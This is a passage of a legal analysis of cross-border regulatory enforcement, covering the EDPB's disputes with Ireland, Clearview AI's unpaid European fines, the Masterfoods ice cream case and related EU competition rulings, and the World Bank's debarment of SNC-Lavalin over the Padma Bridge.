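Because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, other authorities have repeatedly used Article 65 to demand tougher action from the Irish regulator. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Several authorities objected, and in 2021 the Board ordered a higher fine. The Irish regulator then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

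In December 2022, after objections to Ireland's draft decisions about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board told the Irish authority to carry out new investigations into matters the drafts had not covered, including the use of sensitive data. The Irish authority asked the EU's General Court to annul those instructions, arguing that the Board could settle disputes about a draft but could not tell an independent authority what to investigate.

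The General Court rejected this in *Data Protection Commission v. Board* on 29 January 2025. It reasoned that authorities may object to gaps in an investigation as well as to its conclusions, and that the Board must be able to have those gaps filled. A national authority's independence does not exempt it from the GDPR's cooperation system.

WhatsApp challenged the Board's 2021 decision itself. The General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible in 2022, reasoning that the Board's decision was a preparatory step and that WhatsApp should contest the final Irish decision in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed in *WhatsApp v. Board*. It held that the Board's decision directly concerned WhatsApp because the Irish authority had to follow it on the disputed points, and it sent the case back to the General Court to decide the merits. A company in this position can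 therefore challenge the Board's decision in Luxembourg as well as the fine in its national courts.

The Board is thus less supranational than the European Commission. It can oblige a national authority to fine a company but does not impose the fine itself, whereas the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models directly under the AI Act.

These rulings give other authorities little power to make Ireland take up the OpenAI files. The usual procedure for objections begins only after the lead authority has sent out a draft. A new EU regulation will generally give lead authorities fifteen months to produce one, with one possible extension, but it applies only from 2 April 2027, according to Cyber Security 360.

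The Irish authority has changed how AI developers behave without obtaining a ruling on whether they broke the law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way for people to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

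### Clearview AI in London

Clearview's software collects images of faces from the public internet and converts each into numbers that describe its features. A client uploads a photograph, and the system returns the closest matches with links and other information. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts the database at more than 60 billion images.

In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed. By then it had no British clients, and it said it served only foreign police and national security bodies and their contractors.

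The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It accepted that the company's service was connected with monitoring people in the UK, because clients used it to find out about them. But the GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". The tribunal thought this exclusion covered a service used only by foreign states for law enforcement and security, and so concluded that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

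The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 three judges reversed the ruling. The summary in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) explains that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, such as national security. Clearview had argued that British regulation of a service so closely tied to foreign governments' work would breach comity. The judges did not accept that a private company falls outside the law because its clients are foreign governments. Ashfords adds that they found the evidence about Clearview's clients insufficient, since some were private organisations.

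The judges also interpreted "monitoring" broadly. A company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting information that someone may later use to profile them, even if no human is watching. They compared this to a CCTV camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording. The law also covers a company whose processing is related to someone else's monitoring, so it applied to Clearview even though its clients ran the searches.

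The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was justified. On 19 December 2025, Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, and Ashfords described that appeal as undecided in March 2026. By then, almost four years after the fine, no tribunal had ruled on Clearview's conduct. If Clearview wins the appeal, the fine will probably be cancelled permanently, but if it loses, it can still dispute the alleged breaches and the fine before the First-tier Tribunal.

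### Clearview's other European fines

Clearview has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority there, so each national authority could bring its own case. Four of them fined it, as did the UK's ICO.

| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
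| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for failing to comply with the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines come to almost €96 million, and no authority is known to have collected any of it. Clearview contested the British fine but largely ignored the others. When the Dutch authority announced its decision, Clearview's chief legal officer called it "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". He said the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU.

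On the Upper Tribunal's reading, he was wrong to conclude from this that the GDPR did not apply. He seems to have been right so far about enforcement. Clearview's assets are in the United States, and a European regulator would have to go through an American court to seize them.

### Why courts do not collect foreign penalties

In 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". English and American courts still follow this rule. It matches the territorial limit on a state's power to enforce its laws, because punishing someone is an exercise of sovereign power. The rule also spares judges from deciding which foreign governments' penalties deserve their help, which could embarrass their own government.

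The outcome then depends on what counts as a penalty. In the early 1890s both the US Supreme Court and Britain's Privy Council considered a New York judgment against Henry Attrill, a company director who had signed a false statement about the company's capital. New York law made such directors personally liable for the company's debts. Both courts held that this was not a penalty in the international sense, because the money went to a creditor rather than the state.

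Modern American law makes a similar distinction. Most US states, including New York, where Clearview is based, have adopted a uniform act under which their courts enforce many foreign judgments for money. The act doesn't cover judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties, and an administrative fine that goes to a government is a clear example of what it excludes.

A private claimant has a better chance than a regulator of collecting money abroad. A French rights holder sued the San Francisco art publisher Alan Wofsy for copying photographs of Picasso's works, and in 2012 obtained a French award of €2 million because Wofsy had breached an earlier court order. Wofsy argued in California that the award was a penalty and therefore unenforceable. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed, partly because the money went to the rights holder. In 2022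 it also rejected his argument that American fair use made the judgment unenforceable, because it did not consider his copying fair. A rights holder who wins damages in Munich from an AI developer might therefore be able to collect them in California, but a German regulator could not collect a fine there.

States can agree by treaty to collect each other's penalties, and EU countries do so for many fines. The United States has no such arrangement with the EU or the UK for data protection fines. The GDPR requires most companies that it covers but that have no EU establishment to appoint a representative in the Union. But according to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, authorities cannot make the representative pay for the company's own breaches.

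### What a regulator can do without assets to seize

A regulator can still act against people within its reach. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that using it is illegal. The Dutch authority's chairman said in 2024 that he was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case could expose the managers to arrest if they travelled to Europe, but prosecutors would first have to take up the complaint.

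These measures have limited force against Clearview because it can do without European customers. OpenAI could not ignore Italy so easily. The Garante's provisional ban in 2023 cut OpenAI off from Italian users, and within a month the company had published new privacy information and given people a way to object. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban had an immediate effect that the later fine never did. OpenAI kept those changes even though it eventually won in court.

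Regulators may not collect fines quickly even from companies with assets or a business in Europe. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, and left it to reconsider the case. The campaign group noyb claims that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has issued against large companies have been collected, according to PPC Land, though that figure partly reflects pending appeals. But a valid fine could be collected from Amazon's European property and revenue, whereas Clearview could lose every remaining appeal in London and still refuse to pay.

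## The European Commission against an Irish judgment: the ice cream freezer case

In March 1998 the European Commission ordered Ireland's leading ice cream manufacturer to stop enforcing a contract term that the Irish High Court had upheld six years earlier. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission was not bound by the Irish court's judgment, and that Irish courts could not issue rulings that conflicted with the Commission's decision.

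### How the two rulings came about

HB Ice Cream, a Unilever subsidiary, supplied freezers to Irish shops free or for a nominal rent, on condition that the shops kept only HB products in them. Mars began selling ice cream in Ireland in 1989 through its subsidiary Masterfoods, and that summer many shopkeepers put Mars products in HB's freezers. HB told them to keep to the condition.

In March 1990 Mars asked the High Court to declare the condition void under Irish law and under Articles 85 and 86 (now 101 and 102) of the European Community's founding treaty. Article 85 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 86 prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. HB brought its own action to stop Mars from encouraging shops to break their agreements. On 28 May 1992 the High Court dismissed Mars's claim and granted HB a permanent injunction but no damages. Mars appealed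 to the Irish Supreme Court.

Mars had also complained to the Commission in September 1991, while the High Court case was still running. The Court of Justice's *Masterfoods Ltd v HB Ice Cream Ltd* (2000) describes what followed. In July 1993 the Commission told HB that its arrangements appeared to break both articles. HB proposed changes, and in August 1995 the Commission announced that it intended to approve them. It then found that the changes had opened fewer shops to competitors than it had expected, so it sent HB new objections in January 1997 and adopted its decision on 11 March 1998.

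The Commission relied heavily on a survey of Irish shops, according to the Court of First Instance's *Van den Bergh Foods Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2003). Shops had 1.5 freezers on average, and shopkeepers thought 1.57 was ideal in high season, so few had room for another. HB owned every ice cream freezer in about 40% of outlets. A shopkeeper who wanted to sell Mars products could end the agreement with HB on two months' notice or install a second freezer, but the Commission thought few would. It also found that HB had long held more than 75% of the market for single-wrapped ice creams. HB answered that shopkeepers kept its freezers because they liked them, and that competitors sold little because customers preferred HB.

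The decision declared the condition unlawful in shops that had only HB freezers. It ordered HB to stop the infringement and tell those shops that the condition was void, but did not impose a fine. HB now had an Irish injunction protecting a condition that the Commission had told it to abandon.

HB asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the decision. In July 1998 the court's president suspended it until the court ruled. Meanwhile the Irish Supreme Court had asked the Court of Justice whether it should wait for the outcome, and the Court of First Instance paused its case until the Court of Justice replied.

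### Why the Commission's decision prevailed

The Court of Justice first explained why the High Court's judgment did not bind the Commission. The treaty made the Commission responsible for defining and carrying out the Community's competition policy. National courts could also apply Article 86 and the prohibition in Article 85, even after the Commission opened its own case. But the Commission could not fulfil its role if a national judgment bound it. It could therefore adopt a decision at any time, even if a national court had already reached the opposite conclusion about the same agreement.

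The Court gave little further argument for this, but there is a practical reason for it. If a national judgment bound the Commission, a company could protect a Europe-wide practice by winning one lawsuit in one member state, perhaps against an opponent who argued the case badly. Res judicata would not normally have helped HB either, because the Commission had taken no part in the Irish lawsuit.

National courts do not have the same freedom. Under the treaty, a Commission decision binds the company it is addressed to, and every authority in a member state, including its courts, must avoid jeopardising the treaty's aims. The Court had already ruled in *Delimitis* (1991) that national courts should avoid conflicting with a decision the Commission was only contemplating. It considered this even more important once the Commission had decided. The suspension of the decision against HB made no difference,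 because a suspension is only provisional and EU acts are presumed lawful until annulled or withdrawn.

A national judge who thinks a Commission decision is wrong can ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid. If the company has already challenged the decision in the EU courts and the national case depends on the result, the judge should normally wait for the final ruling. Otherwise the judge might enforce a contract that the EU courts later confirm to be unlawful, or refuse to enforce one they later approve. A judge who waits must consider whether either side needs interim protection.

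The Irish Supreme Court therefore had to wait for the Court of First Instance, unless it chose to refer the question of the decision's validity to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice did not explain what would have happened if the Supreme Court had already issued a final judgment for HB. The Commission could still have prohibited the condition, but it is less clear whether Mars could have reopened the Irish case.

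### The terms that changed in between

The High Court and the Commission examined slightly different arrangements. The High Court ruled in 1992, three years before HB revised its terms, and the Commission's 1998 decision concerned the revised ones. The Court of Justice did not discuss this difference in its reasoning. It concluded from the Irish Supreme Court's account of the case that the injunction could remain in force only if the Commission's decision was invalid. That seems right, since a permanent injunction would have kept Mars out of HB's freezers under the new terms as well as the old.

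HB relied more heavily on the changes when it went to the Court of First Instance. It argued that it had altered its distribution system because the Commission had indicated in 1995 that it would approve the result, and that businesses would stop settling cases if the Commission could change its mind. The court replied that the 1995 notice had set out a preliminary view and invited comments, and so gave HB no firm assurance. At most, HB could have expected the Commission not to pursue its 1993 objections. The 1998 decision followed new objections, based on how the revised system had worked in practice. Even if the Commission had formally approved the new terms, it could have withdrawn its approval because of how they had worked.

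HB also objected that the case involved an Irish company selling to Irish consumers through Irish shops, and that the Commission's guidance said it would normally leave a complaint to the national courts if they could protect the complainant. The court rejected these objections. Most ice cream manufacturers in the Community used similar conditions, Unilever companies were important in several member states, and other national courts and authorities were considering parallel cases, so the Commission had good reason to seek a consistent answer.

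The court upheld the decision on 23 October 2003. The Irish Times' *Masterfoods wins battle in ice cream war with Unilever* quotes HB's managing director as conceding that the company could no longer impose exclusivity in the about 40% of cases where it was the only supplier of freezers. Unilever appealed again, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeal in September 2006. Just Food's *Ireland ECJ rules against Unilever in ice cream battle* reports that this ended a 15-year legal battle.

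The Commission won, but because of the suspension, HB did not have to comply with the 1998 decision for more than five years. In October 2003, Mars's appeal was still pending before the Irish Supreme Court.

### Article 16 and the ban on national clearances

Until May 2004, only the Commission could exempt an agreement that restricted competition but had enough benefits to justify it. Regulation 1/2003 then let national courts and competition authorities apply the EU's competition rules in full. This made conflicting decisions more likely, so the regulation included the *Masterfoods* rule as Article 16.

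Under Article 16(1), a national court may not contradict an existing Commission decision on the same agreement or practice. It must also avoid conflicting with a decision the Commission is considering in a case it has opened, and the court may pause its own case to do so. The court can still refer questions to the Court of Justice. Article 16(2) forbids national competition authorities to contradict an existing Commission decision. Article 16 does not require the Commission to follow a national court or authority. It covers only competition decisions under what are now Articles 101 and 102, so it does not by itself apply to the Commission's decisions on AI models.

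A national authority cannot declare that a company has complied with EU competition law. The Polish competition authority investigated Telekomunikacja Polska, the country's dominant telephone company, and decided that it had committed no abuse under Polish law. The authority closed the EU side of the case without ruling on the merits. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged the outcome, and two Polish courts held that the authority should also have ruled that there was no breach of EU law. The authority appealed to the Polish Supreme Court, which referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

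The Court of Justice's *Prezes Urzędu Ochrony Konkurencji i Konsumentów v Tele2 Polska sp. z o.o* (2011) sided with the Polish competition authority. Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 lists the decisions that national authorities may take, such as ordering a company to stop an infringement, accepting commitments or imposing fines. If they find no infringement, they can decide only that they have "no grounds for action". Under Article 10, only the Commission can find that a practice does not breach the rules. The judges feared that a national finding of no breach might prevent the Commission from later finding one. The Polish authority had explained that a company might rely on ne bis in idem, the rule against double jeopardy, to block a second case.

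Chilling Competition's *The Perverse Effects of the Court's Ruling in Tele2 Polska* (2011) pointed out that the Commission had never used its power under Article 10. After the ruling, therefore, a company that a national authority had investigated thoroughly and found innocent had little prospect of a binding decision in its favour from anyone. A decision to close the case offered some comfort, but the Commission or another national authority could open a new one.

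*Tele2 Polska* limits only competition authorities, so a national judge can still dismiss a competition claim on its merits, as the High Court did in HB's case.

### Similar agreements of another firm

The British courts had to decide how far the *Masterfoods* rule extends when the Commission has examined similar contracts but not the ones before the court. In 1991 Bernard Crehan leased two pubs in Staines, near London, from a company called Inntrepreneur. The leases required him to buy his beer from a named brewer at list prices. Both pubs lost money, and he gave them up. When Inntrepreneur sued him for unpaid beer bills, he claimed damages, arguing that the beer tie broke EU competition law.

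Estates Gazette's *Crehan v Inntrepreneur Pub Co (CPC) and others* explains that the Commission had never ruled on Inntrepreneur's leases. Inntrepreneur had asked it to approve them but later withdrew the request, and the Commission left the matter to the national courts. But it had ruled on other companies' beer ties. In 1999 it exempted Whitbread's ties, even though it found that they met the first of the two tests for an infringement in *Delimitis*, which asks whether such agreements together make it hard for competitors to enter the market.

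The trial judge heard detailed evidence about the British beer market and disagreed with the Commission about market entry, so Crehan lost. The Court of Appeal awarded Crehan damages because it thought the judge should have deferred to the Commission. According to Law Gazette's *CLARIFIED*, this was the only time a UK court had awarded damages for a breach of the EU ban on restrictive agreements.

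The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that award in July 2006. In *Inntrepreneur Pub Company (CPC) and others v Crehan*, Lord Bingham said that EU law forbids national courts to contradict EU institutions "on the same subject matter between the same parties". It does not require them to accept the Commission's view of the facts in a dispute between other parties about a different subject. A ruling that Whitbread's agreements restricted competition does not conflict with a ruling that Inntrepreneur's did not. The Commission's view of the market was therefore evidence, perhaps highly persuasive, but a judge who found it wrong after hearing the case could not defer to it.

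According to Stanley's summary in *European briefing*, the Law Lords also said that a Commission decision binds a national court when both are dealing with the very same agreement, or when the national judgment would in practice undermine the Commission's decision. The second situation would arise, for example, if a court enforced an agreement by injunction while the Commission was considering an amended version between the same parties. On that view, HB could not escape the rule by pointing to its new terms.

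Stanley thought the outcome was clear and fair to the parties, but worrying for competition policy. The Commission has economic expertise that most judges lack, and a pub tenant has far less money for expert witnesses than a large company. These are good reasons to give the Commission's findings a lot of weight, but weaker reasons to make them binding on Inntrepreneur, which had no chance to contest them when the Commission was considering Whitbread.

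### When a second fine is double punishment

HB could not have relied on the rule against double jeopardy. The Irish case was a private lawsuit, and the Commission did not fine HB. The rule matters when two authorities seek to fine the same company, because EU law treats many large administrative fines as criminal penalties for this purpose, however national law classifies them.

In 2010 the Belgian postal company bpost changed the discounts it gave to firms that collect and prepare mail for several senders. Belgium's postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in 2011 for discrimination. The competition authority considered the same discount system an abuse of bpost's dominant position, and in 2012 it fined the company a further €37.4 million, after taking the first fine into account. In March 2016 a Brussels court annulled the postal fine because it found no discrimination. Eight months later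 the court also annulled the competition fine, because it punished bpost a second time for the same facts. Belgium's highest court set that second judgment aside, and the Brussels court then asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

Until then, the EU courts had applied a narrower version of the rule in competition cases. Two cases counted as the same only if they involved the same facts, the same offender and the same protected legal interest. A company that had won against a postal regulator could not have relied on the rule against a competition authority, because the regulator protects fair access to postal services and the authority protects competition.

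In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice dropped the requirement of a common legal interest, so competition cases now follow the same test as other double jeopardy cases in the EU. Only the material facts must be the same, meaning events inextricably linked in time and space and involving the same offender. The final judgment annulling bpost's postal fine appeared to count as an acquittal, and the Brussels court had to decide whether the facts were identical.

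Even if they were, the competition fine could be lawful. The law must make clear in advance which conduct could lead to two sets of proceedings, and it must provide for coordination between the authorities. According to a notice of the judgment by the Court of Justice (2022), the two cases must also be sufficiently coordinated and close together in time, and the combined penalties must match the seriousness of the offences. A company acquitted by one regulator can therefore still be fined by another if the two are enforcing rules with different aims.

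The Court was stricter about two authorities enforcing the same rule. On the same day as *bpost*, it decided a case about the German sugar producers Nordzucker and Südzucker. According to a Court of Justice press release, Germany's competition authority had fined Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel, in a final decision that mentioned a telephone call between the two companies about the Austrian market. Austria's competition authority used the call as evidence in its own case.

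The Court again asked whether the material facts were the same. That depended on whether the German authority had penalised the cartel's effects in Austria as well as in Germany, for instance by counting Austrian sales when it set the fine. If it had, the Austrian authority could not pursue the companies again, because both authorities were enforcing the EU's ban on cartels and a second case would serve no separate purpose. If it had penalised only the effects in Germany, the Austrian authority could proceed.

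The Charter right applied in these cases also binds the Commission, which is why the distinction in *Tele2 Polska* matters. If a national authority fines a company and a court annuls the fine on the merits, the company may be able to invoke double jeopardy against a later Commission fine for the same conduct. The company has no final decision to rely on if the authority merely closes its file.

### Judges below an administrator?

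HB and the Italian government objected to the *Masterfoods* rule in its early form. HB argued that a Commission decision should not bind a judge as an EU judgment does, or deprive a party of its right to be heard in court. Italy thought the duty to cooperate with the Commission could not take away national courts' independent jurisdiction, particularly when the Commission's decision was under challenge and suspended. The concern is serious because the Commission investigates a company, brings the charges and decides the case, while a judge has no stake in the outcome.

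The usual reply is that the EU courts can overrule the Commission. A company can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A national judge who doubts that a decision is valid can refer the question to the Court of Justice. On this view, national judges defer to the EU courts and follow the Commission only until those courts have ruled.

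The Court of Justice had to defend that reply in a hard case in 2012. The Commission had fined Otis and other lift manufacturers for cartels, and then sued them in Brussels on behalf of the EU, which had bought lifts for its own buildings. The Commission's decision that the companies had broken the law bound the Brussels judge, even though the Commission was now representing the claimant. The Court accepted this because the companies could challenge the decision before the EU courts, which review both the law and the facts. The Brussels court also remained free to decide whether the cartels had caused the EU any loss.

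EU courts sometimes overturn major Commission decisions. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Intel, because the economic analysis behind it was inadequate, but the ruling came thirteen years after the fine. The courts have also traditionally given the Commission some latitude on complex economic questions, and those may be the questions on which a trial judge who has heard the witnesses is most likely to disagree with the Commission.

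The reply is weaker still for a company that does not challenge the decision in time. A company in HB's position has about two months. The Italian government pointed out in *Masterfoods* that a company that could have challenged a decision directly but missed the deadline cannot later attack it through a national court. A judge who believes the Commission was wrong may then have to rule against the company anyway.

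## The World Bank and the Padma Bridge acquittals

In February 2017 a Toronto court acquitted three people of bribery over a bridge in Bangladesh, two of them former executives of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin and the third a businessman. The company's main subsidiary was then almost four years into a ten-year ban from World Bank projects, which it had accepted over the same bridge, and the acquittals did not end the ban.

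The European Commission prevailed over an Irish injunction because EU law required Irish courts to give way. The World Bank, an international body that lends to governments for development, has no such authority over Canadian courts, but it did not need any because it was deciding only who could work on projects it financed.

### The bridge and the settlement

The Padma Bridge was meant to connect south-western Bangladesh with the rest of the country, at a cost of about $2.9 billion. The World Bank agreed to lend $1.2 billion of this, and SNC-Lavalin bid for the contract to supervise construction. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing* (2016) dates the first reports of corruption to March 2011. The Bank's investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, received these reports and later shared information with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).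 The Bank also sent evidence to the Bangladeshi government in September 2011 and April 2012.

When it cancelled the loan on 29 June 2012, the World Bank (2012) claimed to have "credible evidence corroborated by a variety of sources" pointing to a conspiracy among Bangladeshi officials, SNC-Lavalin executives and private individuals. It had offered to continue if Bangladesh put the suspected officials on leave, set up a special team of investigators and let a panel of foreign experts follow their work. Bangladesh agreed to the team. But according to answers the World Bank (2012) published in July, Bangladesh would not remove the officials, and its Anti-Corruption Commission refused any formal duty to share information with the panel.

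The World Bank could not order a prosecution in Bangladesh, but it could withhold its money until one looked likely. It was still withholding the money in December, when its *Statement on Padma Bridge* (2012) made its support conditional on "a full and fair investigation". Bangladesh eventually built the bridge with its own money.

On 17 April 2013 the Bank announced a settlement with the company. The Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc. and over 100 affiliates for ten years, the longest debarment it had ever agreed in a settlement. SNC-Lavalin Inc. accounted for more than 60% of the parent group's business. The World Bank (2013) described the misconduct as "a conspiracy to pay bribes and misrepresentations" in bids for contracts. Its investigators had also found misconduct in a second project, to bring electricity to rural Cambodia. The rest of the group could keep bidding if it complied with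 the agreement, and full compliance could shorten the debarment to eight years.

### The Canadian trial

By September 2013 Canada had charged four men with bribing foreign public officials. Kevin Wallace, Ramesh Shah and Mohammad Ismail were former SNC-Lavalin employees, and Zulfiquar Bhuiyan was the alleged intermediary. The company was not a defendant.

The case depended on telephone calls the RCMP had intercepted. To get permission for the wiretaps, the police relied on four informants who had contacted the Bank. White Collar Post's *Corruption Prosecution Collapses After Wiretap Evidence Excluded* explains that the police met none of the informants and spoke to only one, by telephone. Three of the four were repeating what other people had told them, and the police never spoke to those people.

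Justice Ian Nordheimer ruled in January 2017 that no judge should have authorised the wiretaps. Canadian law required reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed or was committing an offence, and the police had offered "nothing more than speculation, gossip, and rumour". They had also failed to show that they had no other reasonable way to investigate. He excluded the recordings because the wiretaps violated the defendants' constitutional right against unreasonable searches. The prosecutors admitted that they could not expect a conviction without the recordings and called no evidence. The court then acquitted Wallace, Shah and Bhuiyan, the three men still on trial.

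### Two outcomes that can both stand

The acquittals do not prove that the Bank punished an innocent company. The court acquitted individuals, whereas the Bank sanctioned a company that had agreed to the sanction. The settlement also covered Cambodia, which was not part of the Canadian charges. Nordheimer harshly criticized what the police had told a judge when they applied for the wiretaps. He did not assess what the recordings contained or everything the Bank had gathered by 2013.

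The settlement does not prove that the three men were guilty. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants certainty and an end date. The Bank's announcement said that another firm, Alstom, had acknowledged misconduct in Zambia, but it did not report an admission by SNC-Lavalin. No tribunal weighed the full evidence about the bridge, because the company settled before a hearing and prosecutors presented no evidence at the men's trial.

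The Bank responded to the acquittals without defending its evidence. According to the Dhaka Tribune, it said it shares its findings so that national authorities can determine whether anyone broke national law, and that each authority decides how to handle them. The company remained debarred for another four years. On 20 April 2021 it announced that the Bank had lifted the sanction about two years early. Willkie's *SNC-Lavalin announces end of World Bank debarment* (2021) attributes this to the Bank and an independent monitor having confirmed that the company complied with the settlement. Among other changes, the company had appointed a chief integrity officer and begun checking all third parties it worked with.

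### Power through contracts

The Bank's jurisdiction over a firm comes from the loan agreement and the bidding documents. The borrowing government promises in the loan agreement to follow the Bank's procurement rules, which define corruption and fraud. It then includes those rules in the bidding documents for each contract. A firm accepts the rules by submitting a bid, and usually also agrees to cooperate if the Bank investigates.

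The World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 102* (2017) concerned contracts in Ethiopia and Nepal. For one Ethiopian contract, the loan agreement referred to the Bank's 1999 rules, while the bidding documents used definitions from 2004. The Board applied the 2004 version because the firm had agreed to the bidding documents, whereas the loan agreement was between Ethiopia and the Bank.

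The Bank can stop paying for a firm's work wherever the firm is incorporated or keeps its assets, so it does not need help from foreign courts, as a European regulator would to collect a fine from Clearview. A firm that does not want such contracts has little to lose, and the same limit would apply to AI developers if governments or lenders made safety a condition of their contracts.

### From investigation to sanction

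A case normally begins with the Integrity Vice Presidency. If its investigators think they can prove misconduct, they submit their accusations and evidence to the Bank's Suspension and Debarment Officer. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, he or she sends the firm a notice with a recommended sanction. The firm is usually suspended from new contracts from then on.

The firm can send the officer a written explanation, which may lead to a lighter recommended sanction or end the case. If the firm does not contest the case, the recommended sanction takes effect. For example, Cleary Gottlieb's *World Bank Debars India-Based Power Equipment Company* (2025) reports that Transformers and Rectifiers, an Indian company accused of making improper payments to officials over an electricity project in Nigeria, did not contest a debarment of at least three years and seven months.

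A firm that contests the case goes to the Sanctions Board, which reviews the evidence from the beginning and can hold a hearing. Angelique International, the firm in the Ethiopian and Nepalese case, went through both stages. It admitted that an employee had bribed an Ethiopian procurement specialist over one contract, but denied bribing anyone in Nepal. The officer first recommended a debarment of at least nine years, then reduced it to four after reading the firm's explanation. The Board set the minimum at four and a half years. By then Angelique had been suspended for almost 20 months, and the debarment ran from the date of the Board's decision.

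Firms can settle instead, as SNC-Lavalin did. Most never reach the Board. According to the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*, the Bank sanctioned 850 firms and individuals over public-sector projects between July 2006 and June 2025. Of these, 425 did not contest the case, 263 settled and 162 received a Board decision.

The Bank can choose among several sanctions, or combine them:

- **Debarment with conditional release.** This is the usual sanction. The firm is excluded for a minimum period and can return only after it satisfies the Bank's integrity compliance officer.
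- **Fixed-term debarment.** The exclusion ends on a set date without further conditions.
- **Conditional non-debarment.** The firm can keep bidding, but the Bank will debar it if it fails to meet certain conditions. The rest of the SNC-Lavalin group received this sanction.
- **Restitution.** The firm pays money to remedy the harm. In a settlement reached in the year to June 2025, IQVIA's Indian consulting business paid $200,000.
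- **Letter of reprimand.** The Bank publicly criticises the firm but does not exclude it.

A debarred firm cannot work on the Bank's projects as a subcontractor either. The Bank also publishes a list of debarred firms that other customers can check. But it cannot imprison anyone or seize a firm's property.

### How the same facts can lead to opposite findings

A Canadian criminal court can convict only if it is sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the Sanctions Board needs to find only that it is "more likely than not" that the firm engaged in misconduct. If the evidence leaves both about 70% confident that a firm's executives agreed to pay a bribe, the court should acquit the executives and the Board should find against the firm.

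The burden of proof also differs. The Bank's investigators must first show that misconduct more likely than not occurred, and the firm must then show that its conduct probably was not misconduct. In a criminal trial, the burden normally stays with the prosecution throughout.

Under the Bank's rules, the Board is not bound by formal rules of evidence and decides how much weight to give each document or statement. It can consider second-hand accounts that a criminal court might refuse to hear. The Toronto court excluded the intercepted calls because of how the police had obtained them, so it never weighed their content. A body without such an exclusionary rule could consider the same recordings and find a conspiracy.

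Weak evidence is still weak under the looser rules. If the Bank had relied only on the four informants, a careful panel might have found against it even under the lower standard. The Bank may have had much better evidence, but its files are confidential, and no panel tested them because the case was settled.

### Mutual recognition among development banks

In April 2010 the World Bank Group and four regional development banks (African, Asian, European and Inter-American) agreed to enforce each other's debarments. A firm that bribes someone on a World Bank project can therefore lose access to contracts from all five. The debarment of SNC-Lavalin Inc. qualified for enforcement by the other four banks.

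The agreement covers a debarment only if it meets these conditions:

- It is based on at least one of four practices that the banks define in the same way: corruption, fraud, coercion and collusion.
- The bank that imposed it has made it public.
- It lasts for more than a year.
- The bank imposed it after joining the agreement and within ten years of the misconduct.
- The bank reached its own decision and was not merely recognising one from a national court or another international body.

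A bank can also decline to enforce a debarment if enforcement would conflict with its legal or institutional obligations. Otherwise it enforces the debarment without re-examining the evidence, so the firm cannot contest the facts again.

The last listed condition keeps national verdicts out of the system. If Canada excluded a firm from its own public contracts and one development bank copied that decision, the others would not have to follow. The conditions also do not make an acquittal a reason to refuse recognition. The banks trust each other's procedures much as EU states trust each other's courts, but they have not extended that trust to national courts.

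In the year to June 2025, the World Bank enforced 20 debarments that other banks had imposed on firms and individuals. Sixteen came from the Inter-American Development Bank, three from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and one from the Asian Development Bank. They included an 11-year debarment of the Ecuadorian telecommunications company Telconet for corruption. The World Bank also notified its partners of 26 of its own debarments, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

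### The Supreme Court of Canada on the Bank's immunity

Before they successfully challenged the wiretaps, the Canadian defendants tried to find out what the Bank's investigators had known. The RCMP's own records were poor because the lead officer had taken no handwritten notes and had lost his emails to a computer problem. In December 2014 Nordheimer ordered the Bank to produce documents, reasoning that it had waived its immunity by voluntarily giving information to the police.

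The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously set the order aside on 29 April 2016. The treaties that founded the Bank's main lending institutions, which Canada has made part of its law, provide that the institutions' archives "shall be inviolable". According to the headnote to *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), this protects the Bank's entire collection of stored documents from search and compulsory production. The Bank cannot waive this protection, but a copy it has given to someone else is no longer part of its archives. Its staff also have immunity for their official acts, which the Bank can waive only expressly.

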